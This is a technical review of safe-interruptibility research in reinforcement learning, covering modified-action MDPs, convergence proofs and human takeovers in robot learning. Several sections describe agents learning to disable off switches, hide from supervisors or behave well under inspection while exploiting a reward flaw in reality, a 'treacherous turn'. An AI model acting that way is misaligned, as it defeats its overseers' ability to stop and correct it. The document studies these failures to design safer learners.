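Langlois and Everitt introduced the modified-action MDP, a model that separates the action an agent chooses from the action it executes. It is an ordinary MDP with an extra function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. They call π the virtual policy, and they call the policy the agent actually carries out the empirical policy. In the terms of the 2016 paper, these are the base policy and the interruptible policy. The 2016 interruption scheme with a constant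 θ is a special case of this model.

The function P_A can depend on the whole policy, so what happens in one state may depend on what the agent would do in another. The model therefore covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network before letting it act. It also covers faulty motors, exploration noise and damage the agent does to itself.

P_A doesn't change over time, so the model doesn't cover a button that becomes more reliable during training. The convergence results for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the learner executes every action in every state infinitely often. Langlois and Everitt warn that ε-greedy exploration doesn't guarantee this when something else can override the agent's choices.

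An agent could gain reward by getting around modifications in two ways. It could move to states where the modifications do less harm, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call a preference for policies that do this an adversarial state incentive. The agent could also change its policy so that it triggers fewer modifications on the current step, for example by appearing harmless to a supervisor who inspects it. They call a preference for this kind of policy an adversarial policy incentive.

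### Four ways to define the best policy

In an ordinary MDP, maximising total reward directly and solving equations for the Q-values both lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt show that the two objectives can lead to different policies once something modifies the agent's actions.

Reward maximisation means choosing the policy with the highest expected total reward when P_A determines the executed actions. Evolution strategies, a form of policy search, do this by trying many variants of a policy, measuring the total reward from each, and favouring the variants that do best. A modification affects these totals like anything else in the environment, so this objective creates both adversarial incentives.

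The other three objectives use an equation of the form

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[value of the next state s′]

and the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. They differ only in how they value the next state:

| Objective | Algorithm | Value of the next state | Response to modifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | Highest Q-value | None |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | Average Q-value under π | None |
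| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Average Q-value under P_A | Allows for them in future states |

Virtual Sarsa is the update that the 2016 paper calls Safe Sarsa, and empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa.

As in the 2016 proofs, the modifications don't appear in the equations for Bellman optimality or virtual policy value, so the solutions are the optimal Q-values and policy for the unmodified MDP. Langlois and Everitt prove this for Bellman optimality in a single sentence, but count it among their more significant results because it covers any modification that depends on the policy. One disadvantage they point out is that such an agent will not learn to avoid damaging itself.

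Empirical Sarsa accounts for action modifications only in part. Its estimate of the next state's value includes the effect of modifications there, so it can learn to avoid states where they lower its reward. But an action's Q-value is the reward expected if the agent actually executes that action, so the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value even if P_A will almost certainly replace it. Empirical policy value therefore creates a state incentive but no policy incentive.

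This objective is also circular, because the policy depends on the Q-values, which depend on P_A, which depends on the policy. In an appendix, Langlois and Everitt give an example in which no policy fits its own Q-values. The example has one state, and γ is 0.9. Action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state. If the policy always chooses action 3, the agent executes action 2 instead. Otherwise, the agent executes the action the policy chooses.

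For an agent that always takes action 1, action 3 has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so it should switch to action 3. If it always takes action 3, that value drops to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so it should switch back. Mixing the two actions doesn't help, because action 3 is then always worth more than 2 and the agent should choose it every time.

There can also be two solutions. Keep the same three actions, but suppose the only modification is to replace action 1 with action 2 nine times out of ten. An agent that always chooses action 3 values it at 10 and has no reason to change. For an agent that always tries action 1, the next state is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.6, so action 3 is worth only 1 + 0.9 × (−1.6) = −0.44. The Q-value of action 1 is still 2, so this agent also has no reason to change. Langlois and Everitt's statement that if a solution exists, it is the only one and empirical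 Sarsa converges to it therefore can't be true in general. Their results for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are unaffected, because both have the highest Q-value as their limiting target, and the ordinary contraction argument applies.

### A supervisor who tests the policy first

To compare the algorithms, Langlois and Everitt built an environment called Simulation-Oversight. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but one time in ten the environment sends it to the other. The agent can then complete the task properly, exploit a flaw in the reward function, or abort. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality, and aborting earns −3.

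Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor draws an action from the agent's policy for the simulation. If that action exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task.

The researchers ran each of four algorithms 100 times, with 10 million steps per run. All 100 runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from these policies and the rules of the environment:

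| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task properly would average 1.8.

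Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn that exploiting the flaw in reality is worth 3, because that is what it earns when the supervisor doesn't step in. The supervisor still sometimes doesn't step in during training, because the agent explores on 10% of its steps and so about 7% of the supervisor's tests draw an action other than exploiting. Both algorithms started with the intended behaviour, because of the order in which the program broke ties, and earned close to 2. As their Q-values became more accurate, their reward fell to nearly −3.

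Empirical Sarsa learns that choosing reality usually ends in an abort, so it chooses the simulation. It doesn't learn to behave well there, because exploiting the flaw earns 1 and completing the task earns 0. Its Q-values for the simulation don't account for how its choices there affect the supervisor's decision in reality.

Evolution strategies compare the total reward of whole policies, so they can detect this connection. They needed orders of magnitude more data, but found the policy with the highest reward, which completes the task in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt describe this behavior as a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent deliberately does worse in some situations so that a supervisor will trust it in more important ones.

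They argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because these algorithms make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor. But this helps only while the supervisor is present. Without one, both algorithms would exploit the flaw on every real task, because they have learned the best policy for a world with no supervisor.

### Why no algorithm passed both tests

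Langlois and Everitt also ran the four algorithms on modified versions of the off-switch and whisky environments. They added a cell to the off-switch grid so that interruptions depended only on the agent's current position. They shrank the whisky grid from 6 × 3 cells to 4 × 2. Wandering loses the agent less reward on a small grid, so they also made most of the drunk agent's random moves lead away from the gold.

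| Algorithm | Presses the button? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The table shows which way the final policy was most likely to move at the first real choice. The main text describes 15 runs of 100 million steps, but the appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million.

Virtual Sarsa's result for the button is the least certain. Its average probability of pressing the button rose near the end of training, and individual runs switched back and forth between the two strategies. The researchers attribute this to a constant learning rate of 0.1. They used it in this environment because the shrinking learning rates in their algorithms propagated the loss from permanent interruptions extremely slowly.

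Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn as if the agent will always carry out the actions it chooses, so they do not disable the off switch, but they do drink the whisky. The designer wants the agent to ignore changes to its actions when they come from the off switch, but not when they come from the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies take both kinds of change into account, so they avoid the whisky but also disable the off switch.

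A designer can get both right with Q-learning by recording the executed action in the off-switch environment and the chosen action in the whisky environment. When a drunk agent chooses to go right but stumbles left, the program then records the action as going right and the result as ending up on the left, so the agent learns that drinking the whisky makes the gold harder to reach.

Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can use this method only if the modification in a state depends on the policy only through what it does in that state. In Simulation-Oversight, the probability of a forced abort in reality depends on the policy for the simulation, so a fixed set of transition probabilities can't describe it.

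### How much of the disagreement is about words

Virtual Sarsa counts as on-policy only if the agent's own policy is the virtual one, as Langlois and Everitt assume. Virtual Sarsa is off-policy during an intervention if the agent's policy is the one it carries out.

With this definition, the explanation in *AI Safety Gridworlds* correctly predicts all eight results in the table above. The two off-policy algorithms leave the button alone and drink the whisky, and the two on-policy algorithms do the reverse. Virtual Sarsa is therefore weak evidence against the explanation, because the disagreement is mostly about what to call the algorithm.

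Evolution strategies are a stronger counterexample. Both they and empirical Sarsa are on-policy by either definition, because both evaluate a policy from the actions the agent executes. Yet in Simulation-Oversight, empirical Sarsa avoids the supervised task, while evolution strategies produce an agent that deceives the supervisor. A designer therefore can't predict which of these will happen just from knowing that an algorithm is on-policy.

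An experiment in the appendix shows even more variety. The agent chooses one of three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and then the episode ends. The environment is more likely to execute an option if the policy gives it a low probability. Langlois and Everitt report these results:

| Algorithm | Probability of choosing 1, 0, −1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa, empirical Sarsa | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | −0.46 |
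| Evolution strategies | 0.02, 0.33, 0.65 | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51, 0.49, 0.00 | −0.54 |

Evolution strategies learn to favour the worst option so that the environment usually executes the best one. Although Empirical Sarsa is on-policy, it learns the same policy as Q-learning because it accounts for modifications only in future states, and here there are none.

REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, does slightly worse than the algorithms that ignore the modification. The researchers leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work. Evolution strategies and REINFORCE are both on-policy and adjust the policy directly, yet they learn very different policies. A2C's behaviour in the off-switch environment is therefore a poor guide to policy search in general.

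Off-policy learning isn't sufficient to make a learner ignore interruptions either. Rainbow had to record the executed action before it could do so. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) use an off-policy algorithm to teach simulated machines to avoid emergency stops. Each stop ends the episode and gives the preceding action a reward of −1. In a lunar landing task, a version that learned only from the stops avoided them by staying away from the ground. This doesn't contradict the 2016 theorem, because the penalty makes avoidance the explicit goal, whereas the theorem leaves the reward unchanged and treats a stop as one of the agent's own actions. The result shows that an off-policy algorithm will readily learn to avoid interventions if its data records them as something bad that happened after its action.

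For algorithms that learn Q-values in a table, two design choices explain the results: which action the program records and which next action the target uses. The term "off-policy" describes only the second. Evolution strategies have no such target, and interventions affect them by changing the total reward.

### Agents with a memory

The agents in these experiments act on their current observation. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the modified-action MDP to agents that can observe only part of the state and have to remember the rest. It combines the extended MDP with the 2016 interruption scheme, sets θ to 1, and adds a rule for when the agent gets control back.

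Conrad and colleagues study a simulated drone that has to avoid other aircraft using incomplete and delayed traffic data. A pilot or a safety system sometimes takes over briefly. The drone's memory keeps updating during the takeover, but with observations from manoeuvres its own policy didn't choose. They found that after an interruption, the memory holds less usable information about the task and the drone is more likely to collide with another aircraft. A learning rule that ignores interruptions wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because an interruption after training can still change the memory the policy relies on.

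They train the drone with PPO, a policy-gradient method that also learns to estimate future reward. On interrupted steps, they remove the part of the update that would adjust the policy based on an action the drone didn't execute, but they still use those steps to train the estimate of future reward. This resembles empirical policy value, because replacing the policy's current action doesn't directly affect its update, but later interruptions can still influence what it learns.

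Conrad and colleagues want the policy to take interruptions into account so that it can recover from them. Their three new designs also tell it whether someone replaced its last action, and which action it had proposed. The best design had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than a standard policy with memory, and 69% fewer mission failures caused by interruptions. It did no worse on flights without interruptions. The standard policy had also trained with interruptions, so that experience alone doesn't explain the improvement.

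## What the paper and its successors proved beyond the old theory

The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires a learner that can return to every state and try every action there again and again, which a drone cannot do after hitting another aircraft. The theorem also requires a finite table and a task whose next state depends only on the current state and action. Orseau and Armstrong's general definition drops all of these requirements, and they prove Theorem 18 at that level of generality. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) dropped a different assumption, that nothing else in the environment is learning.

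### Optimal from where the learner stands

If mistakes can be permanent, no learner can be guaranteed to do as well as an agent given a correct model of the environment from the start. Suppose one of two doors leads to a room with no reward and no way out. The learner has to choose a door before it can find out which one that is.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, compare the learner's value at each step with the value of the best policy from that point on. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the two tends to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far tends to zero. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps spent on them tends to zero.

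In the 2011 definition of asymptotic optimality, the same policy produces the history and is compared with the optimal policy. In Orseau and Armstrong's definition, the interruptible policy produces the history, but the base policy is compared with the optimal one. Their definition must hold for every initiation function, including one that never triggers an interruption. In that case the two policies are the same, and the definition reduces to the 2011 one. An agent can therefore be safely interruptible only if it is asymptotically optimal when it is never interrupted.

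The strong version is hard to achieve in general. Lattimore and Hutter consider a task in which the action "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives none. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down" actions. But another environment might give a reward of 1 forever after a long enough run of "down" actions, and the agent would never find out. They conclude that no policy is strongly optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states this result for deterministic policies only. The restriction matters because *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that an agent that explores at random can be strongly optimal, if it doesn't look too far ahead. Orseau and Armstrong started from a weakly optimal agent from 2011, so Theorem 18 gives only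 weak safe interruptibility.

### Why AIXI was unsuitable

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the best-known model of an ideal learner. It gives every computable environment a starting probability, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. Orseau had already proved that AIXI is not weakly asymptotically optimal, because in some environments it eventually stops exploring.

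*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how this happens in a simplified case. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of ½ to the reward staying at 0 forever and ¼ to it being 1 from the beginning, and spreads the remaining ¼ over later starting times. The discount factor is 0.9.

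Always taking the safe action is worth 5. Trying the risky action once at the beginning, and going back to the safe one if it gives no reward, is worth ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 4.5 = 5.875, so the agent should explore. If it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that this action never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 4.55, so the agent takes the safe action from then on. If the risky action starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent misses half of the available reward on every later step.

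This behaviour is sensible given the agent's beliefs, but it does not meet the definition. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) notes that Bayesian agents can fail this way even with a finite list of deterministic environments, all of which they consider possible.

### The first model that still fits

Lattimore and Hutter's agent has a numbered list of all deterministic computable environments. It discards every model that has made a wrong prediction and follows the optimal policy for the first model left. At step t, it also starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/t, acting at random for log t steps.

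The agent changes its model only finitely many times, because it only moves down the list and can't move past the true environment, which never makes a wrong prediction. But the model it settles on may still be wrong about things the agent never tries. Suppose "up" gives a reward of ½ and three "downs" in a row unlock a reward of 1 on every later step. A model without the unlocking rule fits the data as long as the agent keeps taking "up". The bursts are meant to expose such models, and they get longer because the length needed isn't known in advance.

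No computer could run this agent, since no program can always find the first consistent model. Lattimore and Hutter prove that every deterministic agent a computer could run fails even the weak test, because an environment can calculate the agent's next action and give a reward of 1 for any other action. They also prove that for some discount functions that make an agent look further ahead as it gets older, no policy passes. Orseau and Armstrong use a constant γ, for which the 2011 agent passes.

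They make two changes to the agent. The first is to explore more. To discover the three-step secret, the agent has to start a burst, pick "down" three times by chance, and have the button fail at all three steps if somebody keeps pressing it. If the button fails with probability 1/log t, the original agent manages this at step t with a probability proportional to

1 / (t × (log t)³)

These probabilities have a finite sum, so the agent might never discover the secret. With the original amount of exploration, the button would have to fail with probability 1/log(log t), which Orseau and Armstrong call "unsatisfyingly slow". After a million steps, it would still fail on 38% of presses, compared with 7% for 1/log t.

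At step t, the modified agent starts a burst with probability √(t+1) − √t, or about 1/(2√t). In its first million steps, it starts about 1,000 bursts and spends about 12,000 steps exploring. The original agent would start about 14 bursts and explore for about 100 steps over the same period.

The second change is that the agent keeps the same model between bursts, even if that model makes a wrong prediction. This simplifies one of the proofs, and Orseau and Armstrong expect the theorem to hold without the change.

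### The two halves of the proof

Theorem 18 covers this agent in every deterministic computable environment. If θ = 1 − 1/log(t+1), its base policy is weakly safely interruptible. The proof introduces a third policy, the optimal one for the model that the agent finally settles on. Call it the settled policy. The gap to be closed then has two parts:

(optimal − base) = (optimal − settled) + (settled − base)

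The exploitation half deals with the second part. After the agent has settled on a model, its base policy differs from the settled policy only when it explores. If it doesn't explore during the next τ steps, both policies get the same reward over those steps, and discounting makes any later difference small. Orseau and Armstrong let τ grow as the eighth root of t. The number of steps with an exploration burst in the next τ steps then grows roughly as t^(5/8), so their share of all steps approaches zero. Interruptions don't affect this argument, because the definition compares the policies as if interruptions had ended.

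As written, this half is slightly incomplete. It shows that the average gap is probably small at any late time, but the definition requires the gap to tend to zero with probability 1. Applying the same bound only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on gives the stronger conclusion, a method Lattimore and Hutter had used in 2011.

The exploration half shows that the settled policy is good enough. Suppose it isn't, and falls short of the optimal policy by at least some fixed amount on a fixed share of steps. On each of those steps, some sequence of τ actions would prove the settled model wrong, where τ is now a constant. The agent tries that sequence with a probability of roughly

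1/√t × (1/log t)^τ × (1/number of actions)^τ

The factors are the chances of starting a burst, of the button failing τ times, and of picking the right actions. For large t, any power of log t grows more slowly than the fourth root of t, so the product shrinks no faster than 1/t^(3/4), and its sum over t is infinite. The agent therefore tries a revealing sequence at some point and discards the model. But it was supposed to keep that model forever, so the assumption is false.

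The guarantee gives little indication of how long this takes. With two actions and a three-step secret, the probability at step one million is about one in 42 million.

Much of this comes from the 2011 proof, including the division into two halves, the argument that the model settles down, and the contradiction. Orseau and Armstrong generalise one of its lemmas, quote another unchanged and repair a third. The third lemma originally stated that if a false model leads to a bad policy, following the truly optimal policy will expose the model. This is wrong if the model's only error is to overestimate a reward. For example, "down" might give a reward of 0 when the model predicts 1. Taking "up" forever never exposes the error, while following the policy that is best according to the model means taking "down", which exposes it at once. The 2016 lemma therefore states that at least one of the two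 policies will expose the model.

The new mathematics in Theorem 18 balances the agent's bursts of exploration against the interruptions. It doesn't follow from the convergence theorem for Q-learning, because there is no finite MDP and the agent may never see the same situation twice. It is a fairly close adaptation of another theorem, which was then five years old.

### What off-policy learning means without Q-values

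The agent in Theorem 18 learns by discarding models rather than by updating toward a target, so the usual distinction between Q-learning and Sarsa doesn't apply to it. Each model predicts what follows a given action, and the agent checks that prediction against what followed the action it executed, regardless of who chose the action. In this limited sense the agent learns off-policy, provided its history shows executed actions.

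But Q-learning's guarantee, which holds for any behaviour policy that keeps trying every action, has no equivalent here. Lattimore and Hutter discuss a comparable property for general environments, in which the gap has to vanish on every possible history, not only those the agent produces. No policy has this property, even on average, because AIXI would then have it too, and it doesn't. They write that their own agent "must be allowed to choose its actions itself".

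Under Theorem 18, an operator can override the agent more and more often, as long as the agent still has infinitely many stretches in which it explores without interference. The 1992 theorem already included the equivalent condition for Q-learning, but Orseau and Armstrong had to work out how much uninterrupted exploration was enough for the universal agent.

### When the best available policy is worth nothing

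Lattimore and Hutter point out that if we compare an agent with the best policy from its current position, one that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there.

Cohen and colleagues prove that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything, assuming that the true environment offers no way to collect nearly the maximum reward forever. If the agent ever gave up on some sequence of actions, it would miss out in some computable environment where one more attempt unlocks the maximum reward from then on. So if the agent keeps getting opportunities to destroy itself, it eventually does. For a weakly optimal agent, the proof requires these opportunities to come up on a fixed share of its steps.

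A stop button doesn't remove this danger under the schedule in Theorem 18, because the exploration half of the proof relies on infinitely many bursts in which the button fails. If a robot keeps returning to the edge of a cliff and a person presses the button every time, one such burst can be enough for the robot to fall, and it would then pass the test for safe interruptibility.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest guarantee. Their agent leaves all exploration to a mentor, who might be a human, and asks for help less and less often. In the limit it does at least as well as the mentor, though not necessarily as well as possible.

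### Learning from somebody else's interruptions

El Mhamdi and colleagues begin with two self-driving cars on a narrow road, Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. His braking slows Bob's car, so Bob's car learns to follow closely, which makes Adam afraid to brake even though his controls still work.

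Nobody interrupts Bob's car, but it will still learn to prevent Adam's interruptions, even if it uses Q-learning and records every action it executes. The 2016 method treats an interruption as one of the learner's own actions. Adam's braking isn't an action of Bob's car, so it is part of that car's environment.

The 2016 definition doesn't fit this situation either, because it measures a policy against the optimal one. Which policy is optimal for Bob's car depends on what Adam's car does, and learners that keep adapting to each other may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by the way the agents learn. It has two conditions, which must hold for every initiation function and interruption policy:

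1. Some sequence θ tends to 1 and still lets the agents try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
2. Given the agents' current Q-tables, the state and the action, the probabilities for the next Q-table don't depend on θ.

An interruption is allowed to change which experiences an agent has, but it must not change what the agent learns from each one. For a single agent, Q-learning and Safe Sarsa meet this requirement, but Sarsa doesn't.

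The condition still allows interruptions to have some influence on the agents. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that interruptions can make the agents update some entries more often than others. If the agents could settle into several patterns of behaviour, these uneven updates may push them towards a particular one.

The first condition gets harder to meet as the number of agents grows. In the worst case, a combination of actions occurs only if every agent explores and every button fails. For m agents, the paper sets both probabilities to a constant divided by the mth root of n on the nth visit to a state. This appears to be a slip, because multiplying the 2m probabilities gives a figure proportional to 1/n², which has a finite sum. Using the 2mth root instead gives a figure proportional to 1/n, whose sum is infinite, and for one agent it matches the square roots in the 2016 paper. With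 that correction and a constant of 1, each button still fails on 1% of presses at the ten-thousandth visit with one agent, 10% with two, and 63% with ten. The paper's alternative schedule, which uses logarithms, has no such problem.

### Which steps a learner can safely delete

Agents that see each other's actions can each store a Q-value for every combination of actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such "joint action learners" satisfy the new definition if they use Q-learning and explore enough. Once Bob's car has an entry for "I speed up and Adam brakes", it no longer matters who made Adam's car brake. This extends the 2016 idea of recording the executed action to every agent. The drawback is the size of the table, since ten agents with four actions each have more than a million combinations in every state.

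Independent learners, which store values only for their own actions, are not safely interruptible. The counterexample is a game in which two agents, a and b, each choose 0 or 1. Both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Interruptions force a to play 0 and b to play 1. Suppose b currently prefers 0 and explores by choosing at random on 20% of its steps. Without interruptions, b plays 0 on 90% of steps, so a earns 0.9 on average by playing 0. If both buttons are always pressed and each press takes effect with probability θ = 0.9, b plays 0 on only 9% of steps, and a's average for playing 0 falls to 0.09. Agent a doesn't observe b's interruptions, so it learns the lower value as if it were part of the game.

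El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by signalling every agent after each step on which any agent was interrupted. The agents then skip that step when they learn. In the game, this leaves only the steps on which b chose freely, and agent a again earns 0.9 by playing 0.

In the multi-agent model, the interruption happens before the environment responds. Given the state and everybody's actions, the reward and next state don't depend on whether anyone was forced to act, so deleting interrupted steps removes good and bad outcomes in equal proportion. Deleting whole interrupted episodes can make a bad action look good when the person waits to see how the action turns out before stepping in. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that deletion fails if it depends on the outcome. For example, if the agents deleted every step that led to a particular state, they would learn that nobody can reach it.

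The repair also discards a lot of data. With θ at 0.9 and both buttons pressed all the time, two agents can use only 1% of their steps for learning.

### What the reviewers questioned

The machine-learning conference NIPS accepted the paper in 2017 and published three reviews of it. All three found the paper well motivated, but one described its setting as very limited, noting that the analysis covers only Q-values stored in a table, leaves out on-policy methods and includes no experiments. The same reviewer said that deleting every interrupted step seemed "overly strong". Another reviewer pointed out that cars of different brands might not tell each other about interruptions, and questioned part of the proof that deletion is harmless. That part, as written in the appendix, correctly applies the chain rule for probabilities.

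One reviewer also asked whether either definition of safe interruptibility implies the other, and neither does. The new, dynamic definition protects the learning process from interruptions but doesn't guarantee that the agent learns a good policy. A learner that never changes its Q-table satisfies the second dynamic condition trivially and can satisfy the first by exploring, but it learns nothing and generally fails the 2016 test. Conversely, an agent that starts with the optimal policy and never explores passes the 2016 test but fails the dynamic one because it doesn't try every action.

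Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, questioned an assumption shared by both earlier papers, that an operator can interrupt the agent in any state. In their example, an adversary makes a dangerous state look like a harmless one. The agent takes the action that is best in the harmless state, which keeps it in the dangerous one, where the operator can't interrupt it. An agent that keeps exploring will eventually take the other action and escape. However, continued exploration prevents it from ever completely following the optimal policy, which the 2016 definition requires it to do.

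## Human takeovers in robot learning before and after the paper

People took control of learning robots long before 2016, mostly because a robot exploring alone could take far too long to find any reward. Some designers of these robots may already have relied on off-policy learning to keep the person's actions from distorting what the robot learned. If so, part of the 2016 paper's idea was in practical use before anyone proved a theorem about it.

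### Teachers and joysticks before 2016

Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, trained simulated agents to collect food and escape from enemies on a 25 × 25 grid. Lin played two games in the agent's place, collected all the food in both, and recorded the states, actions and rewards. The agents then replayed these recordings alongside their own experience. Some agents used Q-learning, and others used an early actor-critic method, which keeps a policy (the actor) separate from an estimate of how much reward that policy will earn from each state (the critic).

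Lin explained why old data affects the two methods differently. If the current policy takes a good action in some state but the agent replays a bad action from its past, the critic's estimate for that state drops, because it is updated as if the current policy had taken the bad action. Q-learning estimates the value of each action separately, so the replay does no harm when those values are stored in a table. Lin cited Watkins's convergence result as the reason. The 2016 paper draws much the same contrast between Q-learning and Sarsa, but with a person's interruptions instead of the agent's replayed actions.

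Lin's agents used neural networks, which weakened this protection, so they skipped any past action that their current policy was unlikely to take. The actor-critic agents did best when they skipped actions with a probability below 0.2. The Q-learning agents did about equally well with limits of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, but badly with no limit.

Lin made an exception for the taught lessons and let the agents replay every action in them, because the lessons were nearly optimal. The teaching therefore relied more on a good teacher than on off-policy learning. Lin still argued that the teacher need not be an expert, since the agent works out what each demonstrated action is worth instead of copying it. Teaching made almost no difference in an easier version of the task and sped up learning in a harder one. It mattered more for a robot that had to dock with a battery charger. Without a teacher, the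 robot quickly learned to avoid obstacles, which kept it from ever touching the charger. After one lesson, it could learn the task.

Clouse and Utgoff had a teacher step in during learning in *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (1992). *Bootstrapping Memory-Based Learning with Genetic Algorithms* (Sheppard and Salzberg, 1994) describes how the system monitored the agent's progress and, when performance stopped improving, cleared the agent's short-term record of which actions had led to which rewards. An outside teacher then supplied explicit actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) classes this as a contextual instruction, in which the teacher names the next action. The learner was an actor-critic, so Q-learning's convergence guarantee didn't cover it.

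In the 2002 technical report *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, Rosenstein and Barto developed this idea into a system that blends the agent's actions with a supervisor's. In the version for random policies, the system executes the agent's action with probability k and the supervisor's with probability 1 − k, where k can differ between states. This is the 2016 interruption operator with 1 − k in place of θₜI.

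Rosenstein and Barto used the mixture for a different purpose. In one of their tasks, steering a ship, k rises as the agent gains experience, so the supervisor gradually withdraws. The agent also learns to imitate the supervisor. During a full takeover, the update moves its policy towards the supervisor's action, whatever reward follows. A robot that a supervisor kept stopping would therefore learn to stop by itself, rather than learn to avoid the supervisor, but this is also a failure. Rosenstein and Barto warned more generally that a supervisor's input can quickly undo what the agent has learned from rewards, and they were looking for ways to weaken that effect without weakening the supervisor's control.

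The clearest precedent for the 2016 paper is Smart and Kaelbling's *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots* (2002). In the first phase of training, either a simple control program or a person with a joystick drives the robot, while a Q-learner learns from the states, actions and rewards but controls nothing. In the second phase, the learned policy controls the robot. Smart and Kaelbling explain that this works because Q-learning is off-policy, a property they call "very important" for their algorithm. Kaelbling had already described the property in the 1996 survey.

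They tested the method on a real robot that had to drive to the end of a corridor, where it received a reward of 10. In the first phase, a person drove the robot sloppily, often far from the shortest path. By the end of training, the robot did significantly better than any of these example runs and about as well as one of the researchers' best run with the joystick. The whole process took about two hours. In a second task, the robot had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In a simplified simulation with no obstacle and no human-driven phase, fewer than one run in five reached the target within a week of simulated time.

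By 2002, two researchers had stated in print that off-policy learning lets a robot learn its own best policy while a person holds the controls. They didn't discuss whether the robot might learn to resist the joystick, a question that hardly arose in their experiments because the person finished driving before the robot began to act on its own. Orseau and Armstrong considered a person who keeps stepping in, more and more reliably, while the robot is trying to do something else.

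### Corrections stored as data

Later systems let a person or a program step in at any time. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes one in which a classifier hands control to a safe policy when it detects an unsafe state. The safe policy's actions go into a replay buffer, the store of past experience from which a deep Q-learner trains. According to the paper, the method's main advantage is that it can learn from this off-policy data.

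*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to robot arms. Its system, HIL-SERL, learns from camera images to assemble a computer motherboard, fit a timing belt, flip an object in a pan and whip a block out of a Jenga tower. A person watches and can take over with a SpaceMouse, a kind of 3D joystick. The only reward comes from a classifier that decides whether the robot has completed the task, so a takeover does not itself reduce the robot's reward.

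After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded on nearly every attempt at almost all the tasks. On average, their success rate was about twice that of imitation learning with the same amount of human data, and they finished 1.8 times as fast. Luo and colleagues found the corrections crucial, particularly for tasks that are hard to learn from scratch.

HIL-SERL keeps one buffer for 20 to 30 human demonstrations and another for experience from training, and it draws half of every training batch from each. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that human corrections go into both. Suppose the training buffer holds 10,000 steps, including 1,000 corrections, and the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 demonstrated steps plus the same 1,000 corrections. Corrections then make up a tenth of one half of the batch and a third of the other, or about 22% overall. This extra weight wouldn't change the values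 that Q-learning converges to if they were stored in a table, but with a neural network it makes the estimates more accurate near the situations in which people step in.

The target that HIL-SERL uses for its Q-values is

r + γ × (the average Q-value in s′ under the robot's current policy)

HIL-SERL's learning target averages the values of possible next actions over the robot's own policy, even if a person chose the next action. This is the Expected Sarsa target under the base policy, and Safe Sarsa's target uses the same average. HIL-SERL gets the target from RLPD, a reinforcement learning algorithm that combines new experience with previously collected data.

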